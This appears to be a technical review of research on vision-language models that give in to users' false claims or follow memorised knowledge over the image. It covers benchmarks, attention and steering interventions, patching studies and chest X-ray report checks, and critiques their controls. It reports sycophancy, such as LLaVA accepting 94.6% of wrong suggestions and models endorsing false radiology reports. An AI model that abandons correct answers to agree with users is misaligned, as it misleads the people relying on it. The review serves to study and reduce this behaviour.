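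These drops are partly arithmetic, since the shares must add up to 100% and any extra sentence takes some of that total. A harmless sentence of the same length would control for this. But arithmetic doesn't explain why the drop in the video study was about three times as large in models trained to follow instructions as in their base versions.

### The first test on users' claims

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-SY, the first benchmark for sycophancy in vision-language models. It has 150 questions for each of ten tasks: recognising activities, objects, scenes and sports, naming colours and other attributes, counting, judging positions, telling whether an object is present, and saying what an object is for.

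The model first picks one of four options, and the user then asks it to switch to a particular wrong option in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. LLaVA-1.5 gave in 94.6% of the time on average, and 97.1% of the time on colour questions. It gave in most often to the suggestive tone (99.4%) and least often to the forceful one (89.7%). GPT-4V gave in much less often to the suggestive tone (31%) than to the forceful one (57%).

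Li and colleagues then trained LLaVA to resist false claims and noticed that the training had raised its attention to the image after layer 15. To test whether this attention mattered, they raised it directly in the untrained model, using a formula from Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, who had designed it to stop models from describing objects that aren't there:

new score = score + λ |score|

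The table shows the effect of applying it in different layers. The sycophancy rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the model accepted after a correct first answer, and the correction rate is the share of right suggestions it accepted after a wrong first answer.

| Model | Layers amplified | First-round accuracy (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) | Correction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
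| LLaVA-1.5 | 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1–32 | 23.3 | 39.7 | 15.4 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 78.0 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 1–16 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 11.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 16–32 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 1–32 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| BLIP-2 | None | 71.9 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 1–16 | 62.9 | 33.9 | 22.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 16–32 | 71.5 | 34.3 | 24.5 |
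| BLIP-2 | 1–32 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 28.7 |

LLaVA's lowest sycophancy rates are meaningless because amplifying the early layers reduced its accuracy to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A model that can no longer answer the question will also follow the user less often.

Amplifying attention in layers 16 to 32 was the only setting that helped LLaVA. First-round accuracy rose by 3.6 points and sycophancy fell by 30, so the extra attention didn't damage the model's vision. But LLaVA still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong suggestions. The effects on the other two models were much smaller, and InstructBLIP lost 8 points of accuracy.

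The formula may have caused some of the damage. It works as intended on positive scores, where tokens with higher scores gain more. For negative scores, the result depends on λ. Li and colleagues set λ to 1.1 for InstructBLIP, which turns a score of −4 into 0.4 and a score of −1 into 0.1, so the image token with the lower original score now gets more attention. With LLaVA's value of 0.9, the two scores become −0.4 and −0.1, which keeps their order but removes most of the difference. Adding a fixed offset to the scores would preserve both their order and the difference between them.

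### Ignoring users who are right

Amplification in LLaVA's late layers lowered the sycophancy rate by 30 points and the correction rate by 32. The model accepted fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, with no sign that it had become better at telling them apart.

Training can have the same side effect. When Li and colleagues trained LLaVA on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, it accepted only 5.4% of wrong suggestions but also only 1.7% of right ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of both wrong and right suggestions worked better, and the model accepted 25.4% of the wrong ones and 42.1% of the right ones. Pi and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B to resist misleading users, which cut its sycophancy rate from 13.0% to 0.6% but also cut its correction rate from 34.4% to 6.2%.

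A high correction rate isn't necessarily good either, because a model that always agrees with the user has a perfect one. LLaVA's original 98.6% comes mostly from such agreement. *EchoBench* (2025), a benchmark for medical models, therefore also measures corrections after hints that don't contain the answer. These hints should help a model that can use them, but not one that only repeats what the user says.

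More attention to the image can't solve this problem by itself. Suppose the model misreads a dark red car as brown and the user correctly says it is red. Unless the extra attention also fixes the misreading, it strengthens the wrong answer. The model would need some way to judge whether its own reading or the user's claim is more reliable.

Pi and colleagues had some success training a model to judge whether the user is misleading or correcting it. The model first describes the image, then makes this judgement, then answers. Qwen2-VL's sycophancy rate fell to 3.5%, while its correction rate stayed at 28.9%. When they removed the middle step, the correction rate fell to 10.2%, so describing the image again wasn't enough on its own.

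Experiments on text suggest that weakening a claim can work better than removing it. He et al. had a model mark the user's claim in its own prompt, then reduced attention to the marked words. Removing that attention completely cut the share of false claims that Qwen3.5-9B followed from 24.5% to 1.9%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy when the user was right from 97.3% to 92.9%. When the claim kept 30% of its weight, the model followed 6.0% of false claims and was 97.8% accurate when the user was right. This is only a mild test of whether the intervention makes the model reject correct claims, because the model could already answer all of these questions correctly without the user's help.

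### Thirty heads that favour the image or the text

Pan and colleagues raised attention only in a few heads that influence whether the model follows the image or the text. To find these heads by patching, they ran the model on each of ten questions from MC², the benchmark of photographs with misleading texts, with both sources, with only the image and with only the text. They copied each head's output at the last token from each single-source run into the run with both sources, and measured the logit difference between the image-consistent answer and the text-consistent one.

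A head gets a high score only if the image-only patch raises this difference and the text-only patch lowers it. Its score on each example is the smaller of the two changes, with a change in the wrong direction counted as zero. If the image-only patch raises the difference by 0.5 and the text-only patch lowers it by 0.2, the head scores 0.2. The final score is the average over the ten examples.

Pan and colleagues used patching only to choose the heads. The intervention itself copies nothing from another run. It changes the attention scores in the 30 highest-ranked heads, out of more than 1,000:

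new score = score + αc for image tokens
new score = score − αc for tokens of the misleading text

Here c is the head's patching score divided by the highest patching score, so it is close to 1 for the strongest head and smaller for the others. The strength α was 30 in the main experiments. The scores of the question's tokens don't change.

The table shows the results on MC². The share regained is the improvement in accuracy divided by the drop that the false text had caused.

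| Model | Image alone (%) | With false text (%) | After intervention (%) | Lost accuracy regained | Still following the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4 | 47.3 | 79.5 | 85% | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4 | 32.7 | 59.8 | 52% | 16.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.8 | 33.5 | 61.0 | 52% | 25.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.5 | 30.1 | 51.7 | 41% | 24.3 |

With the attention method, every model gained at least 21 percentage points, including InternVL3, which had gained nothing from the steering vector MPS. Only 24% of InternVL3's answers matched neither the image nor the text, compared with 55% after steering with MPS. The attention method therefore restored image-consistent answers where MPS had only removed the false ones.

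The same heads worked on other benchmarks without recalibration. On MMCD's coloured shapes, Qwen2.5-VL rose from 6.9% to 100% and InternVL3 from 36.8% to 97.5%. On the photographs in CLASH, the four models gained between 11 and 27 points. The gains were smaller on PhD, where Qwen3-VL rose from 64.4% to 70.2% on questions with conflicting text. Asking Qwen3-VL to reason step by step achieved nearly as much (69.1%).

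Pan and colleagues also tested whether the choice of heads matters, using Qwen3-VL on MC².

| Heads changed | Image-consistent (%) | Text-consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| 30 random heads | 47.5 | 42.3 |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.8 | 34.9 |
| 30 lowest-ranked heads | 47.2 | 42.5 |
| All heads | 77.1 | 6.1 |
| 30 highest-ranked heads | 79.5 | 5.3 |

Changing random heads had no effect, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing the model arbitrarily. Changing random heads from the same layers produced less than a quarter of the full gain, so the particular heads matter. Changing all the other heads as well added nothing.

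### Is this different from deleting the claim?

In the strongest head, an offset of 30 raises the image's scores by 30 and lowers the text's by 30, which multiplies the image's weight relative to the text by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. That head effectively stops attending to the text. It also nearly stops attending to the question, because the question's scores stay the same while the image's weight relative to it grows by a factor of about 10¹³.

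The effect is strong even in a head with a tenth of the highest patching score, where the offsets are +3 and −3. If the head started with 20% of its attention on the image, 10% on the text and 70% elsewhere, those shares would become 85%, 0.1% and 15%.

Pan and colleagues found that the effect levels off at moderate strengths. An infinite strength would mask the text completely in these heads. So the main experiment comes close to deleting the text from 30 heads, though the rest of the model can still use it.

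One of their controls was meant to separate the effect of strengthening the image from that of suppressing the text. They raised the image's attention scores without lowering the text's, and Qwen3-VL still gave 79.3% image-consistent answers. They conclude that strengthening the image accounts for most of the effect. But raising the image's scores by 30 already leaves the strongest heads with almost no attention for the text, so this control can't separate the two effects. Lowering only the text's scores would be more informative, as would raising the image's scores by only 1 or 2, which would leave the text a substantial share of the attention.

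Masking a claim throughout the model amounts to deleting it, at least in text. When He and colleagues removed all influence of a user's claim inside Qwen3.5-9B, 52 of 55 short replies matched, token for token, the replies after they deleted the claim from the prompt. It is unsurprising that this can restore the correct answer, since the model is more or less answering the neutral prompt again.

Masking the text in only 30 heads is more informative because it shows which parts of the model the false text acts through. In Qwen3-VL, these heads account for most of the false text's influence. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, a quarter of the answers still followed the text after this masking, so other heads must also carry its influence.

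If someone already knows that the text is false, deleting it works better than the intervention. All four models scored 6 to 31 points higher on MC² with the image alone than with the intervention. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using only the trusted source could be a strong alternative in their experiments.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, take a more direct route and leave attention alone. They have a language model rewrite the user's question neutrally, run the vision-language model on both versions and combine the word scores:

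combined score = (1 + α) × neutral score − α × leading score

With α = 0, this is the answer to the neutral question. Larger values push the model away from whatever the user suggested, which is risky when the user is right. Suppose the photograph is dark and the model scores "red" only 1 point above "blue". The user correctly says the car is red, which raises the lead to 5. With α = 1, the combined lead is 2 × 1 − 5 = −3, so the model answers "blue".

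Zhao and colleagues report that their method often made accuracy higher on leading questions than on neutral ones. However, all their leading questions suggested something false, so the method could raise accuracy just by moving answers away from the suggestion. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting the suggestion was enough to answer correctly.

A system that doesn't know in advance whether the text is true needs to decide when to intervene. MACI, the method by Jiang and colleagues, does this with a probe. Pan and colleagues run the model on the image alone and on the text alone, and measure the similarity s of the two sets of word scores. The strength then depends on how much they disagree:

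α = 50 / (1 + e^((s − 0.80) / 0.05))

A similarity of 0.7 gives a strength of about 44, and a similarity of 0.9 gives about 6. When most texts agreed with their images, this version kept most of the benefit of reading the text and did better than using the image alone. But even a strength of 6 multiplies the image's relative weight in the strongest head by more than 100,000, which leaves the text almost no influence there.

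The threshold correctly classified 83% of the conflicting texts and 74% of the agreeing ones. For some of the agreeing texts it misclassified, the model had probably misread the photograph, and the text would have corrected it. A useful correction produces the same disagreement between image and text as a false claim, so a system set to trust the image will overrule both.

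## What do conflicts between an image and memorised knowledge show?

A model that calls a blue banana yellow, although no user has said it is yellow, has become the standard example of a model whose answer leaves out what it detected in the image. Experiments on such conflicts between an image and memorised knowledge show that the image's colour often remains available inside a model that answers from memory, and that switching off a few attention heads can make the model answer with that colour. Some of these findings should also apply to false user claims, but the best-known patching result does not, and it never restored a correct answer.

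### How often does memory win?

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, the dataset behind most of this work. They chose objects with a typical colour, found a photograph of each on a white background, and shifted the object's hue to an unlikely colour while keeping its texture and shading. A second set of images reverses the usual relative sizes of two objects, for example by showing a fly bigger than a strawberry.

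Three models answered two questions about each object. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is the colour in the image, and the correct answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is the memorised colour. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | "This", ordinary image | "This", recoloured image | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", recoloured image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
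| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

Recolouring lowered accuracy on the "this" question by at most about 4 points, and many of the errors were disagreements over hue, such as gold instead of orange. So these models rarely call a blue banana yellow. Much more often, they make the opposite mistake and report the colour in the image when asked about strawberries in general.

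Models do answer from memory instead of the image on some other questions. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and three recent small models got almost none of them right.

### Is the colour still there when the answer is wrong?

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* argues that models detect an object's altered colour even when they answer with the memorised one. The researchers showed ten models 493 recoloured objects and their ordinary versions, then measured the distance between the activations for each pair of pictures. If a model calls a blue banana yellow because it missed the blue, its activations for the blue and yellow bananas should be closer together than when it answers correctly. But the average distance when the model favoured the image's colour was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance when it favoured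 the memorised one. Linear probes for the altered attribute already worked well a tenth of the way through each model, and their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between cases where the model favoured the image's colour and cases where it favoured the memorised one.

The weak point is how the researchers sorted the cases. They compared the scores of the two colour words at the last token of the prompt instead of checking the answer the model wrote. By this measure, InternVL2-8B failed on 212 of the 493 objects (43%). But in the same paper's steering experiments, which used 293 of those objects, the unsteered model got only 16% wrong. InternVL2 therefore probably answered more than half of the 212 "failures" correctly, which would explain why the two groups look alike inside the model.

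The paper also reports that the final gap between the two colour scores predicts success across seven models (correlation 0.85), while the distance between activations doesn't (0.20). The first correlation is nearly guaranteed, because a case counts as a success when that gap is positive. The probes may also be detecting some feature that accompanies "blue" rather than "blue" itself, and the researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test this more directly.

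Li and colleagues checked what a model retains by training a separate network to redraw the picture from the image tokens after the language model's last layer. This network was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add a fifth leg to a horse by itself. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn animals and found the altered number 93 to 98% of the time. For recoloured objects, they identified the altered colour 94 to 98% of the time.

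This is good evidence that the image tokens keep the relevant detail. It is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, at least for legs, because the people did the counting. The image tokens could hold a picture of five legs without any part of the model having worked out "five". Colour doesn't have this problem, since reading "blue" from a blue patch takes no further step.

The reconstructions also can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the question comes after the image in these prompts and can't change the image's tokens.

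### A patch that removes the correct answer

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* used activation patching to study conflicts between an image and memorised knowledge. The researchers asked each model the same question about a blue banana and an ordinary yellow one. Then they repeated the blue-banana run and, at one middle layer, replaced the activations at every token position with those from the yellow-banana run. Across nine models and 100 objects each, this changed 60 to 84% of all answers from the image's colour to the object's usual colour. Replacing only the last token's activations changed 0 to 1%.

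This is the opposite of restoration. The patch replaced the model's activations for a blue banana with those for a yellow one, which changed its answer from right to wrong.

The high flip rate is also unsurprising, because patching the whole sequence almost guarantees one. Every inserted activation came from an ordinary picture, such as a yellow banana, so none could be expected to change the model's answer from the usual colour to the image's, such as "blue". The fact that none of the 900 patched answers changed in that direction is therefore little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the layer's influence runs in one direction.

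Replacing only the image tokens had nearly the full effect in most models, but only 70% of it in Qwen2-VL-7B. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. So layers after that depth still read the colour from the image tokens, and they can overwrite whatever a patch puts at the last token.

A real test of restoration would start from a run in which the model is shown an image of a blue banana and answers "yellow". The inserted activations would have to come from another run on the same image, perhaps with a different question.

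### Heads that answer from memory

Lietzow and colleagues kept the image fixed and varied the question. They showed five models images such as a blue strawberry and asked either what colour the strawberry "here" was or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. For each model, they kept only the objects for which it answered both questions as expected, which left 73 to 212 of 467. They then patched activations at the last token between the runs for the two questions.

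Last-token patching worked here, although it had failed in the other study. The image comes first and is the same in both of Lietzow's runs, so in most of these models the image tokens don't differ. The runs differ only in the question, and its influence has to reach the last token before the model can answer. When the image changes instead, the runs differ in hundreds of image tokens, which a patch at one text token doesn't change.

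Whether last-token patching works also depends on the layer. In a check where Lietzow and colleagues changed the picture and kept the question, last-token patches still worked in the second half of each model. The claim in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* that this kind of patching fails in vision-language models is therefore too general, because that paper showed failure only at the particular layers it patched.

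Only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads mattered much when patched one at a time. Most of these were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards that of the run they came from. Lietzow and colleagues switched off all the promoting heads at once and counted how often the answer changed to the competing colour. The last column shows the results of the same test with heads they picked by changing the picture instead of the question.

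| Model | Heads switched off | Memorised answers that became the image's (%) | Image answers that became the memorised one (%) | Same, with heads picked by changing the picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

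The third column is the best evidence in this literature that a model can represent the image's answer while giving another, because ablation adds nothing that could have supplied the answer "blue". Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the model answers from the image by default and that answering from memory requires additional computation by these heads.

But "red" was the correct answer because the question was about strawberries in general, so the ablation only broke a correct answer. It may also have interfered with how the model understands "usually", in which case the model answered a different question. Lietzow and colleagues accept that the asymmetry they found may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts. They propose asking both questions about both pictures to find heads that respond specifically to the conflict.

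The third and fourth columns also differ partly because the researchers picked heads for their effect on this choice of question. With heads picked by changing the picture, image answers look less robust in most of the models, though even the 40.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B is well below the figures in the third column.

The result extends beyond colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure on odd scenes from the WHOOPS! benchmark, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found nearly all the same promoting heads. Switching off the heads selected using these scenes changed 38 to 59% of memorised answers but only 4 to 14% of image answers. These percentages come from only 17 to 33 scenes per model.

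In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired scenes from the same benchmark with unfinished sentences. Given "The wolf is howling at the" without a picture, a model ranks "moon" above "sun". With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, it usually ranks "sun" higher. When pictures were included, LLaVA-NeXT-7B still ranked the memorised word higher in only 27% of cases.

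They picked the 20 heads that most favoured the image's word and the 20 that most favoured the memorised one, then rescaled their attention at the last token:

image heads: attention to the image × (1 − λ)
memory heads: attention to the text × (1 + λ)

Positive λ raised the share of cases in which the model favoured the memorised word to as much as 74%, and negative λ lowered it to 16%. The decrease resembles restoration, since it shifted 11 of every 27 preferences for the memorised word to the word that matches the image. Applying the same rescaling to 100 random heads had no substantial effect.

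The intervention is crude, because at λ = 3 it multiplies the image heads' attention to the picture by −2, making them subtract what they would normally copy. The percentages also compare only two words. At that strength, the memorised word's average rank among all possible next words dropped from 3rd to 31st, so the model would often have written neither of the two.

Still, the image heads do not seem to be specific to one dataset. On Visual CounterFact, the same procedure again picked 13 of the 20 heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the 20 in Gemma 3. Stopping these heads from attending to the image did not change accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects are present, which stayed at 87% and 84%. Ortu and colleagues infer that models use these heads specifically when the image conflicts with memory. Ordinary questions may instead be easy enough for the models to answer using other heads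 alone.

### How many errors can steering repair?

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* includes an attempt at repair. In one method, ordinary steering, the researchers built a vector from the contrast between recoloured and ordinary objects and added it at every token position.

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of learned features, most of which are zero for any given input. Here it has four times as many features as the activation has numbers:

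z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training rewards the network for reconstructing h with few active features. The researchers then looked for features whose average activity differed most between recoloured and ordinary pictures. They raised the 50 that were most typical of recoloured pictures by a fixed amount and lowered the 50 most typical of ordinary ones, without letting any drop below zero. Finally, they reconstructed the activation from the old and new features and added only the difference to the original:

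h′ = h + W_dec (z_new − z)

Adding only the difference keeps the parts of h that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. In pilot tests, replacing h with the reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%.

This resembles ordinary steering because raising 50 features by a fixed amount adds the same vector whatever the picture shows. Only the lowering depends on the input, because a feature already at zero can't go lower.

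The table shows results for 293 recoloured objects that the researchers did not use to build the vectors. The counts of wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Wrong before steering | Ordinary steering: repaired / broken | Autoencoder: repaired / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41 | 6 / 2 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 48 | 16 / 6 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34 | 11 / 1 | 8 / 2 |

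The largest gain was in InternVL2, where autoencoder steering corrected 14 of about 48 errors and made 3 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4%. Even in this model, about 70% of the errors remained. If most of these errors come from a failure to use a colour the model has already encoded, this method corrects only a minority of them.

Even these figures may overstate the benefit of steering. They show the best of five layers for each model, and the paper mentions no separate set of objects for choosing the layer or strength, and no random vector as a control. Every test object had an unusual colour, so a vector that merely discouraged the usual colour would have improved the results, but it might also have made the model give the wrong colour for ordinary bananas.

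Golovanevsky and colleagues had much more success with a different kind of vector. They subtracted the last-token activations for the "most" question from those for the "this" question, using the same recoloured images, and added the difference over several middle and late layers. This switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from what the model had memorised to what the image showed. The reverse vector switched only 46 to 57% of colour answers the other way.

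The vector contrasts two questions, so it may work by changing which question the model answers. Adding it to a run on "most strawberries" could make the model answer as though asked about "this" strawberry. That control is useful, and it requires the colour to be available, but it differs from correcting a wrong answer to a question the model understood.

Li and colleagues learned a vector instead of computing it from averages. Their benchmark has 3,049 altered images, and the model must answer each question twice, once from the image and once from memory. An item counts as correct only if both answers are right. The vector u has length 1, and the intervention sets the activation's component along it to a constant:

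h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

One value of c selects the image and another selects memory. Li and colleagues learned the vector u in versions of the models they had trained on this task, then used it in the original models with no instruction in the prompt. Averaged over six models, pair accuracy rose from 14.7% with written instructions to 37.7% with u. It was 5.9% with a random vector and 52.7% in the models trained on the task.

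The random-vector control shows that the learned direction matters. The random vector's low score doesn't mean that it damaged the models, because without an instruction, a model whose choice doesn't depend on c gives the same answer twice and always gets one of the two wrong.

Only the image half of each pair is relevant to restoration. When answers should have followed the image, they did so 45.7% of the time with instructions and 54.7% with the vector. This 9-point gain is far smaller than the main reported improvement, most of which comes from getting both halves right on the same item.

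### What carries over to false claims?

In a model with causal attention, image tokens that encode the car's colour still encode it after a later false claim, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones.

For the same reason, the main patching result does not help with false claims. The image tokens accounted for almost the whole effect in the banana experiment, but copying them across in the red car example does nothing.

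Findings about memory heads are unlikely to carry over directly to false user claims. When a model calls a blue banana yellow, it is relying on what it learned in training, whereas a model that accepts a user's claim that a red car is blue takes "blue" from the prompt. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) reports that when a supplied document conflicts with the image, wrong answers are almost always claims copied from the document. Switching off heads that retrieve memorised colours wouldn't stop a model from copying a word. It might help if the user says that the blue banana is yellow, because the claim then matches the memorised colour.

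The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks also change when the image conflicts with a user's false claim instead of memorised knowledge. Ortu and colleagues found that, in conflicts with memorised knowledge, attention blocks tended to promote the image's answer and feed-forward blocks the memorised one. With a false claim, attention has to bring in both the image's answer and the user's, so strengthening attention as a whole favours neither.

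How a model resolves a conflict can change depending on whether the prompt names its subject or shows it in an image. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) gave models text that contradicted what they had memorised about a person or thing. When the prompt named the person or thing, early attention to the contradicting text suppressed the memorised fact. The fact was much harder to suppress when an image replaced the name. A mechanism found in one kind of conflict therefore needs to be tested again in another.

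The default preference for the image over memorised knowledge does not extend to conflicts between the image and text in the prompt. Recolouring an object lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on the "this" question by less than one point, whereas the false descriptions in the experiments by Deng, Cao and colleagues cut the accuracy of a LLaVA-NeXT model of the same size by more than half. Li and colleagues also stated the content of each altered image in a sentence. When told to rely on the evidence, models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time but the image only 45.7% of the time. The sentence is easier to use because it gives the answer outright, as does a user's claim that the car is blue.

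Signals that a conflict exists may transfer between types of conflict better than methods for resolving it. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) found that a single probe could detect both conflicts between image and text and conflicts that involve memory, although the signals peaked at slightly different layers. Such a probe could determine when to intervene on a false claim, as the one in MACI does.

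The late heads that write a colour into the answer are also good candidates, because a model has to produce the word "red" whatever that word was competing with. The heads that steer the choice between sources are less certain candidates. Jiang and colleagues ranked heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B for false premises, and Lietzow and colleagues ranked heads in the same model for memorised answers, so comparing the two lists would be an easy first check.

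## What does it mean when steering brings out no contradiction?

Steering can fail to bring out a correct answer because the model doesn't have one, or because the vector points the wrong way, acts at the wrong layer or is too weak. Eldagla and colleagues steered a model that never contradicted false chest X-ray reports, still got no contradictions, and concluded that the model was uncertain rather than hiding what it knew. They may be right that it hid nothing, but a model that can barely read X-rays would give much the same results.

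### Four models that never contradict a report

Eldagla and colleagues used 738 chest X-rays from an Indiana University collection, 257 normal and 481 abnormal. They paired each X-ray once with its own report and once with a false one, using abnormal reports for normal X-rays and normal reports for abnormal ones. In a harder set, they paired each of 234 abnormal X-rays with the most similar normal report.

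The models had to begin by stating whether the visual evidence SUPPORTS the report, CONTRADICTS it or is INCONCLUSIVE. None of the four models ever answered CONTRADICTS. The table gives the percentages of SUPPORTS, INCONCLUSIVE and unusable answers, in that order.

| Model | Normal X-ray, abnormal report | Abnormal X-ray, normal report | Abnormal X-ray, most similar normal report |
|---|---|---|---|
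| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.4 / 0 / 78.6 | 38.5 / 0 / 61.5 | 39.3 / 0 / 60.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.4 / 0 / 50.6 | 74.4 / 0 / 25.6 | 68.4 / 0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.6 / 0.4 / 0 | 99.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.0 / 14.8 / 6.2 | 97.3 / 2.7 / 0 | 99.1 / 0.4 / 0.4 |

The LLaVA models often gave no verdict at all, so their zeros mean little. Qwen2-VL endorsed nearly every false report.

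Eldagla and colleagues then looked for a hidden contradiction by training a linear probe on the last token, at the second-to-last layer, to separate false pairings from true ones. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random false pairing above a random true one, was 0.638 to 0.654 in the four models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The remaining tests used only InternVL2. The steering vector was the average activation for false pairings minus the average for true ones, and it was added in layers 25 to 31 while the model generated its answer. At seven strengths from 0 to 20, the model never answered CONTRADICTS. SUPPORTS fell from 89.8% to 83.1%, and INCONCLUSIVE rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.

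Removing the INCONCLUSIVE option didn't help either. The model then answered CONTRADICTS for 3.0% of the normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports and for none of the pairings in the other two false sets, compared with 1.3% of the true pairings. Its attention to the image was slightly lower for false pairings (AUC 0.438).

Eldagla and colleagues argue that a hidden "CONTRADICTS" answer should have appeared when they strengthened the conflict signal or removed the option to hedge. Because steering produced only more hedging, they infer that the model represents the mismatch as uncertainty, shifts attention away from the image and follows the text. They recommend keeping the model's attention on the image and getting it to express its uncertainty.

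The evidence for uncertainty is weak, though. The steering percentages are consistent with a sample of 59 pairs, which would mean INCONCLUSIVE rose from 5 answers to 10. Eldagla and colleagues don't say whether hedging also rose when they steered true pairings, or whether a random vector would have had the same effect. An uncertain model should spread its probability over several answers, but the entropy of the model's output didn't reliably separate false pairings from true ones (AUC 0.466, p = 0.24). A model uncertain between two options should also sometimes pick CONTRADICTS when it has to choose, but InternVL2 almost never did.

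### The probe could succeed without the image

The report alone gives away part of the answer in this design. Of the 738 false pairings, 481 (65.2%) contain a normal report, compared with 257 (34.8%) of the true ones. A probe that ignored the image and called every pairing with a normal report false would have this AUC:

(1 + 0.652 − 0.348) / 2 = 0.652

The probes did about that well in all four models, so their results are no evidence that any of the models compared the report with the X-ray.

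Eldagla and colleagues compared the probe with BiomedCLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image and a text match. BiomedCLIP reached 0.595 and InternVL2's probe reached 0.638, and they take this small margin as a sign that the probe found something non-trivial. But the probe could learn that normal reports are more often false in this dataset, and BiomedCLIP couldn't because they used its similarity score unchanged. They leave a text-only control for future work.

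The same imbalance may have spoiled the steering vector. Suppose the model ignores the image, and let N and A be its average activations for normal and abnormal reports. Then

v = (0.652 N + 0.348 A) − (0.348 N + 0.652 A) = 0.304 (N − A)

This vector points from abnormal reports to normal ones. Unless Eldagla and colleagues balanced the reports for this step, steering may mostly have made the model process the report as more normal, and there is no reason to expect that to produce a contradiction.

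Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, avoid this problem with the same collection of X-rays. They cross two reports with image evidence from two other patients, which gives two consistent and two inconsistent pairs. Every report and every piece of image evidence appears once on each side, so a checker that uses only one of them is right exactly half the time. A steering vector can be balanced in the same way, where each bracket stands for an average activation:

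v = ½ [(normal image, abnormal report) − (abnormal image, abnormal report) + (abnormal image, normal report) − (normal image, normal report)]

If the model only adds up separate effects of the image and the report, those effects cancel and v is zero. A nonzero v depends on the combination of the two, as any signal of conflict between them must.

### Can these models read X-rays at all?

Eldagla and colleagues didn't check whether the models could tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one without a report, and list this as future work. Results from two other papers give good reason to doubt that the LLaVA models could. In *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a large set of four-option questions about chest X-rays, LLaVA scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL scored 54.7%, and MedGemma, a model trained on medical data, scored 83.2%. *Worse than Random?* (2024)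 tested models on whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. LLaVA-v1 scored 50% and LLaVA-v1.6 scored 48%, where guessing gives 50%. Neither test included InternVL2.

Larger and newer models also struggle with nearly the same task. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray. Averaged over true and false sentences, the accuracy of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B was within one percentage point of that of a language model that received no image. On a balanced set of questions about whether a finding was present, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

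If InternVL2 can't distinguish normal lungs from abnormal ones, it has no basis for rejecting a fluent report, so it answers SUPPORTS. The probe could still reach 0.65 by using information about the report's text. Steering would strengthen a signal about the report's content, which has little to do with the verdict, and removing INCONCLUSIVE would leave the model with its usual answer. The small drop in attention could also come from the text, since the true and false pairings contain different mixtures of reports. Poor perception would explain all of these results without the model concealing an answer or being uncertain about a mismatch it had detected.

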